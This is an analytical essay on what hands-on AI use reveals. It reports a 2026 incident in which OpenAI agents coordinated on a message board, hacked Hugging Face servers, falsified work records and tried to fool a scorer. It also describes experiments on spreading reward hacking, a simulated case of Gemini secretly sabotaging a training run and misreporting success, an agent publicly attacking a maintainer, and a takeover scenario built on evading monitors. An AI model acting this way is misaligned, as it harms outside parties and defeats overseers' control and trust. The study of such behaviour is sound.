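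Ninety days of public use would show what a model can do and reveal its common failures. It would be a weaker test of how the model behaves inside the company, where it may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Patel would also let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. The public would then gain no experience of the model doing the work that Patel considers most dangerous.

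## When many agents run together: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Public use mostly shows how a model behaves when one person runs one or a few agents at a time, but developers run far more. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

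Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the agents did and the reasons they gave. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and the records of their work.

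### From a note to an attack

The exercises came from ExploitGym, where an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw is useless to an attacker, which is hard to tell in advance. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

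The agents had begun leaving each other messages two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note in a shared service that agents used to install software, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with internet access that the agents weren't supposed to have. In late June, a security alert led staff to the board again, and they decided the exercises could continue.

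On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed the exercises on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings the company missed. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the board or understand what the messages meant.

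A new board appeared on 8 July, when an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and could have got a perfect score by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer (the program that grades the task) would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include.

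About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began handing out assignments. Some agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones. Others tried to falsify records of their work or tamper with the scorer. A search for clues about the scorer led to Hugging Face, which hosted material from similar exercises.

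On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. By evening, they were running their own commands on the servers. OpenAI says they eventually did this on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

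Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating how other agents had gained control of one of its research clusters.

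To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model could assign each agent several motives. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When asked for one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's account also has the agents attacking Hugging Face to get a better test score, but it puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online than on their preoccupation with the scorer.

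### Cotra's five wrong expectations

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five ways their own expectations had been badly wrong. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models were responsible, and Cotra had seen reports that the agents were leaving notes for each other.

| Subject | What Cotra expected | What the investigators found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | A few agents that had broken out separately, several helpers started by one agent, or a test designed for groups | About 1,200 separate agents on the board, about 700 of them in the attack |
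| Messaging | A garbled report of agents summarising their own work, or of agents occasionally seeing each other's files | More than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and several other channels |
| Goals | Stealing the answers | Mainly learning how to fool the scorer |
| Help between agents | Not stated, but the amount of help was a surprise | Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others |
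| Altered records | No sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour, since none had come to light before | False entries in about 7% of the records examined |

These mistakes are useful evidence about intuition because Cotra studies AI risk professionally and wasn't inclined to dismiss it. Several of the guesses also resemble behaviour that ordinary users know, such as a coding agent starting helpers to do part of a job or summarising long sessions. Cotra had too little information and seems to have filled the gaps with familiar behaviour, as a programmer who used agents every day might have done.

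This list is limited evidence, because Cotra wrote it after learning the answers, and people can misremember what they expected. It also covers only surprises, so it doesn't show how many expectations were right. Nobody could have worked out the number of agents from OpenAI's first announcement, however good their intuition. The mistake about goals differs from the others, because stealing answers is no less alarming than investigating a scorer. But on scale, messaging, help and records, the truth was more extreme than Cotra had imagined.

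Even the investigators' understanding changed as they got more data. For their second draft, they had the records of about 285 agents, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them about 1,200 records selected by a simple search, some of which they already had. Cotra says the team discovered the altered records on its second-to-last day.

### Conditions a consumer never meets

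About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model that drove the attack. OpenAI said it had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, never planned to release it, and let only a few staff use it. The model was also being trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

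The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. But these agents also ran without the filters against hacking that OpenAI puts in its products. They didn't have the products' standing instructions or the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. Nobody was there to answer the agents' questions, and OpenAI's system for monitoring models' reasoning wasn't running on these exercises.

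Some agents worked for days, with far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow. Agents were more likely to take part in the message board if they had larger reasoning budgets, and more likely to need it if their task was impossible. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

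An ordinary customer's agent is unlikely to face even a few of these conditions together, let alone share a service with tens of thousands of other agents facing them too. It is hard to say which conditions mattered most without repeating the exercises and changing one thing each time, such as using fewer agents, solvable tasks or a different model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the internal model after the attack.

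Task difficulty and the length of the run both push up the figure of 47. Impossible tasks probably drove agents to look for a way to cheat, but stuck agents also had more time to find the board, since agents that solved their tasks finished and left. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows that a released model could join the attack, but not that its agents would have started one, because agents running the internal model had already done most of the work of building the board and finding the way in.

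OpenAI has since built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its assigned task during ExploitGym exercises. With the scaffold and standing instructions from its public products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the instructions. It also doesn't show what a thousand agents with those instructions would do if they found a message board. But it is consistent with customers seeing far less misbehaviour from the same model.

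OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned about the attack, so this result may overstate how well the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

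### What numbers add

Rare discoveries become likely when many agents run. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out of its test environment. Someone who runs one agent a day would wait about 27 years on average to see one find a way out. If 20,000 agents run, the chance that at least one finds a way out is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

That success affects only one or two runs if the agents really are isolated, but it can affect all of them if they can communicate. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and then the first way into the company's servers, another was the first to run commands there, and hundreds used what they had found. Testing a single agent thousands of times would give a good estimate of how often it makes such a discovery, but would not show what happens after it tells the others.

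The agents also divided the work. Some looked for security flaws, some searched for credentials, and others mainly coordinated. The agent that had taken over the first one's notes sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and many recipients passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent.

The agents introduced rules as problems came up. They used "hold" and "veto" messages to stop others from interfering with shared equipment, and set up mailboxes when the main board became too crowded. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who sent them. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the file, and the first agent thanked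 it after returning.

The agents often coordinated poorly as well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, took their silence as consent and went ahead. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. They confidently predicted when their machines would restart and were wrong. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single long-running agent probably couldn't have, but find it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period the investigators studied.

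The clearest advantage a group had over a single agent was that it could learn from experiments that ended an agent's run. The scorer runs only after an agent has submitted its answer and shut down, so an agent working alone can never use what it learns about the scorer. An agent on the board could arrange for information to reach the others after it shut down, although this might make it fail its own task. Other experiments risked crashing the agent's machine. One volunteer announced such a test and never came back, and within ten minutes the others were warning each other not to repeat it.

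Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents that had little of their budget left. Many of these agents also believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that its score was already lost and that its sacrifice would save hundreds. Not every agent went along. The one that first suggested collecting information about the scorer set up the experiment on its own run, decided the risk to its task was too high, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

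Agents could also give each other permission in place of a user. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Programmers have good reason to feel reassured when an agent stops and asks them before doing something risky, but the same habit did little good here because another agent answered.

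The agents kept some limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, another vetoed it as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. A few agents read the board and refused to take part in the attack. But none of the agents in the investigators' records tried to alert a person, and a search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered it.

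Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. These agents were far from typical, so that rate may overstate the influence of other agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" could mean, only 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. It is impossible to tell from the records how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

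### Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads

The attack has no controlled comparison, but Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran one for a much smaller offence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Vaid wrote down the design and planned analysis of each experiment before running it.

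Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In most conditions, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier work, which marked each piece of code as accepted or rejected. Vaid then changed the record's contents.

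The main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, behaved very differently depending on what it saw. The rates below come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A record containing only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A record containing a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
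| A record containing a teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Someone who tested this model alone would conclude that it usually follows the rule, but it almost never did in a team where one cheat had got through. Permission seems to explain part of the difference, because agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted. The record also contained working code, which may be why many agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected.

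The number of agents had little effect by itself. When the record was empty and didn't explain how code was accepted, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Cheating rose to 14% when agents saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat every time. Over four rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the programming problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its neighbours to cheat too. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

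Warnings helped if they came early enough. After an honest agent warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. In the networks, warnings from honest agents reduced last-round cheating from 30% to 12%.

The habit did not last long. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

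The effect also varied by model. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Not all Claude models resist this kind of influence, however. In another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

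Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Copying a few lines of code is also very different from breaking into a company. Still, one agent in the July attack gave almost the reasons for continuing that Vaid's experiments would suggest. It noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing it.

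A case at Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can also start and spread among research agents without anyone planting it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of 100 agents working on mathematical problems found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for useful techniques. Most of the agents didn't cheat, but to anyone counting only solved problems, the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 that remained.

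### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or investigate how the behaviour had developed during training. They can therefore say much more about what the agents did than about why this model was willing to do it.

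OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It removed details about how the internal model was trained and used, and let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that, while writing and editing, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions.

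Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large part of the data for a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one of the attacking agents had given a harmful change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-looking description, and the agent reviewing this failed to make clear that it was malicious. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but aren't confident that they would have noticed.

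The basic facts are still fairly secure, because the messages survive, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their records, and OpenAI's account agrees with theirs on the main events. The percentages for motives and intentions are much less reliable, because they depend on one AI model's reading of another's reasoning, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced a choice.

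The accounts differ on the altered records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another or had falsified the result. All were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two may have been examining different logs or counting different things, and neither account resolves the difference. Both accounts say that the agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automatic scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people.

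### Halfway to a takeover, or chasing a score

Cotra compared the attack with the typical reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or found an answer file, and wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was Cotra's opinion, not a finding of the investigation.

In Cotra's takeover scenario, a group of agents would first set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers and keep it running without permission. The group would then weaken the systems meant to detect it and bring in newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to those models, the group could gradually gain control of how the company builds AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems. Cotra predicted in August that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months,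 but did not predict a takeover in that time.

A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler: the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do that. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the exercises and the circumstances as an outlier, although the company also calls the attack a "warning shot".

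Much of the evidence fits the reply. The agents went to Hugging Face for clues about the scorer, and when the attack turned up nothing useful, the main organiser of the earlier projects seemed to lose interest in it. The agents discussed their misbehaviour openly in their reasoning and hardly tried to hide it from people. A group with a secret plan to gain power would probably have been more careful.

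But pursuing a score doesn't explain everything they did. Agents shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their remaining chances to help others. Many of these agents thought they had already failed, so they often had little to lose, and OpenAI had also trained the internal model to collaborate. Even so, one agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. Another observed that the group had drifted from the original exercise. A good explanation has to include the agents' influence on each other as well as the score.

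The reply is also less reassuring than it might seem, because an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test has still broken into the company, and developers often set impossible tasks by accident. The explanation matters more for deciding how to prevent such attacks. If the agents were mainly chasing a score, training them to stop when they are stuck should help a great deal, and GPT-6 Astra's refusal to attack the honeypot suggests that it can. If agents readily adopt each other's goals, developers also need to test them in groups, because an agent that stops when working alone might continue when others tell it to.

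Cotra's "more than 50%" is hard to assess because no agreed scale measures the distance to a takeover. The attack went much further than earlier reward hacks in the number of agents, their cooperation and the damage they could do. It went less far in concealment, which every later step in Cotra's account requires. For those steps, the agents would have had to hide from people for months while newer models and better monitoring arrived. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying hard to be secretive, but thinks they easily could have been if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Neither investigation tested that. Cotra's six-month forecast runs until the end of February 2027.

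## Where hands-on experience is the better evidence

For everyday work in conditions unlike those of the July attack, a user's experience can be better evidence than a benchmark score. The user sees how reliable the agent is on that work, what it takes to fit it into a job, and how good its judgement is when a task has no obvious right answer.

### What benchmarks miss

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score, which excludes most hard-to-check work. They also don't test the tool in the setting where people will use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that did well in validation but badly in hospitals. A doctor who had used it for a month might well have been a better guide to its performance than its validation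 scores.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgement on research questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computers for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission.

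The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

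These agents would have scored well on a benchmark made up of the engineering steps, but it would have missed much of the trouble of using them. A fault in the scaffold crashed the sessions, and a person had to write a fix, which then reset one agent 14 times and the other 5 times. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were unreadable. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an easier project, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. A person still had to step in once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some login details.

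Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in much the same ways, but developers have released stronger models since.

Later tests also found weaknesses. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine frontier agents each write 15 papers following up unpublished ideas from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the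 agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

The integrity failures Welleck describes seem to conflict with the logs that Kirgis and colleagues read, which contained no significant reward hacking. The agents in those logs gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them. The scaffold may explain part of the difference. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it. Someone who had worked with only one of these setups could form a very different view of agents' honesty from someone who had worked only with the other.

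Poor judgement limits some dangers. An agent that abandons its best idea within hours is unlikely to carry out a plan that takes months. But agents broke into Hugging Face despite poor judgement. They coordinated badly and spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

### Checkable work and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) build a broader position on this kind of evidence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's ability to automate AI research are of the first kind, so high scores on them could be misleading. All three also worked on the experiments with the two conference papers, so the essay isn't independent support for them.

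Welleck's results support the idea of a gap. Owen and Bye's support it less clearly, because agents struggled to find a good training technique even though a program can measure how well one works. It is also hard to tell whether the gap is growing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of the share of its own research tasks that agents complete without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

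The rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Code is fairly easy to test, so something besides checkability must make writing this code difficult. Two engineers at the same company could use the same agent all day, disagree about how good it is, and both be right about their own jobs.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think we should also ask whether drug testing could become faster. Anyone who has tried to introduce an agent at work has probably met smaller versions of this problem, such as records the agent can't open or a manager who has to approve each use.

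This is a strong argument about how soon AI will transform medicine or the economy, but a weaker reason to be calm about frontier agents, because a misbehaving agent doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The July attack required only one company to run the agents, and Hugging Face became the target without adopting anything. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want society to become much better at withstanding the harm rather than rely on slow adoption for safety.

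### Are the alarming tests contrived?

Practitioners who have never seen an agent scheming may suspect that researchers produce the frightening results themselves, and in some famous cases that suspicion has some basis. An April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, compares two well-known stories with the experiment transcripts.

In the first story, GPT-4 needed to get past a captcha. It hired a worker on TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told this story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people. The model did make up the excuse, but according to the transcripts, the researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track of the task.

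In the second story, a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton presented this as a sign that it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, which had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". A planted email then explained the coming shutdown and how the model might copy itself. Hinton told Quanta that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in one of Anthropic's system cards, so the Apollo transcript may not show what he had in mind.

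A more optimistic version of this criticism is that models deceive people mainly when the situation hints that someone wants them to, much as an employee might take a manager's pressure as permission to break a rule. On this view, more training has mostly made models better at following their developers' intentions, so the pleasant agent users know is a fair sample of how models behave.

The criticism is right about tests like Apollo's, in which researchers tell a model that nothing matters except its goal. If the model then lies, the test shows that it can deceive, but not how often it would do so at work. But Mythos Preview cheated on a fifth of impossible coding tasks after being explicitly told not to, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please anyone. No researcher had scripted the July attack or the cancelled gym booking, either.

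Whether a model is playing a role may also matter less than it seems. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that fears of an AI survival instinct rest on a wrong assumption about intelligence, but she also said that a system with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only role-playing. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is far more pessimistic about AI and makes the same point. It adds that a model can correctly say an action is harmful and then do it anyway, and cites users who caught Claude cheating in everyday work.

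### Anthropic's simulated case studies

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with much less explicit prompting. These tests are also simulations, in which an AI auditor plays the people and computer systems around the model being tested. The researchers then read the transcripts.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team was about to train a model in a way meant to remove its internal representations of introspection. In the message history, Gemini had objected and the project leader had overruled it. Nobody told it to resist. In the main transcript, Gemini replaced a file with zeros so that the training would appear to work but leave the model unchanged, then reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the leader asked detailed questions. Gemini interfered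 secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Together, the 11 other models interfered secretly in only 1 of 220 runs, though many of them interfered openly.

Another scenario put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a company founder who wanted to hide a $35,000 payment from investors. In one run it deleted the payment from a spreadsheet at the founder's request, which is closer to misuse. In another it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop, which is closer to misalignment.

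In the most convincing experiment, which also had the simplest setup, Claude models read transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. They had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the correct answer was always "non-compliant". Lynch and colleagues varied the prompt's description of what would happen to the labels.

| What the prompt said | Wrong labels from Mythos Preview |
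| --- | --- |
| "Non-compliant" transcripts will teach future models what not to do | 86% |
| Nothing about the consequences of a label | 28% |
| "Compliant" transcripts will teach future models what not to do | 17% |

The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused much of the difference. This is close to the rigorous method Mitchell asks for. When Lynch and colleagues added an option to decline, Claude models mostly took it, but several still gave wrong labels in up to 27% of cases.

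Some of the criticism is still valid. The researchers gave Gemini a history of objections, so it may have been continuing a character they had partly written. Its output in 12 of the 20 runs also included a remark that the situation might be a test. In the labelling experiment, a stricter definition of "compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 86% to 7%, mostly because it then refused to label the transcripts.

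The rates are even less useful as forecasts. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models until they found some. Twenty runs is also a small sample. Gemini's 11 secret interventions are consistent with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and a model that never interfered in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 14%. A user can fairly object to anyone who applies these percentages to office work.

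Lynch and colleagues cite a case of an agent turning on a person outside a simulation. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. One incident doesn't give a failure rate either, but no researcher designed this scenario.

### Insiders also generalise from use

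Employees of AI companies are practitioners too, and much of what they believe about AI comes from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, contribute code faster and run more experiments. It says these findings fit "the broader impression many of us have internally" that agents are speeding up research. The measurements are better evidence than the impression, but they mainly cover activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the measurements suggest.

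Almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, so their impressions of agents come largely from one company's product. They use it for AI research, where results are often easy to measure, and discuss it with colleagues who do the same. Agreement among a hundred of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people in different jobs.

One outside check supports the insiders. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This finding is weaker evidence about open-ended work, where the judgement problems appeared.

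Insiders can underestimate agents as well. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in an interview that he never wants to be "in a situation again where we underestimate the AI" (Patel, 2026).

### How Patel's forecast changed

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, June 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is probably further off than many guests on Patel's podcast thought. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy up transcripts, find clips to share and help write essays. Patel rated the models "5/10" at these jobs, and the experience pushed Patel's forecast later.

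Patel's main complaint was that the models didn't learn on the job. A human editor notices what the audience likes and improves over months. A model might pick up Patel's preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. Writing longer instructions didn't solve this, just as reading another student's notes wouldn't teach a beginner to play the saxophone.

Patel put even odds on AI being able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and to learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Patel based these forecasts partly on personal experience and partly on the arguments that developers had little training data for computer use and that long tasks would slow training. Patel still called misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome".

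*Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, a reply to the essay, called this a "Skill Issue" and said the limits existed only for people not fully using the technology. More practice might well have produced better transcripts, but the basic observation has held through more than a year of better models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from November, Patel says that GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

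Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's reasons came mainly from mathematics results and company data, not podcast tools. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high school mathematics competition. In 2026, they solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. During the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used agents most went from about $1,000 worth of use a day to over $7,000. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

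Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at. Developers can measure whether a change helps, for example by testing how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Improvements also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it proved useful for much else. An AI that was excellent at little besides AI research could therefore help build successors that were good at everything.

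Patel correctly judged from experience what the tools lacked, but missed the possibility that AI could transform research without first learning to work like an employee. Editing more transcripts would not have revealed that possibility. One reader, who used AI every day at work and was seeing nothing like this, asked whether Patel had "a real job" doing the same. Patel replied that current models are still worse than people at almost everything. The two may largely agree about present AI, but they disagree about whether progress in one narrow field will spread to the rest.

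The new forecast could also be wrong. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is defining measures that models can't game. Owen and Bye's test also counts against Patel's argument, since agents had a measurable goal and fell far short of the human result. The two rejected conference papers matter less here, because Patel's argument doesn't require agents to be good at open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI progress may not depend on it.

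In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. These estimates don't cover how such an AI would behave. The two also disagreed about how much it matters that current AI models are mostly nice. Users can confirm first-hand that current models are mostly nice, but the debate is about whether this would last in systems far more powerful than people.

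### What personal use shows, and how to learn more from it

How far to trust personal experience depends on the claim.

| Claim | How much personal use shows | Better evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability on the user's own tasks | A lot, if the user checks the finished work | A record of every attempt, including failures |
| Limits of present capability | Something about the tasks and model the user tried, little about others | Experts grading new problems, computer-checked proofs, tests of the strongest models |
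| Conduct under pressure | Little, because most sessions involve hardly any | Impossible tasks and honeypots, with ordinary tasks for comparison |
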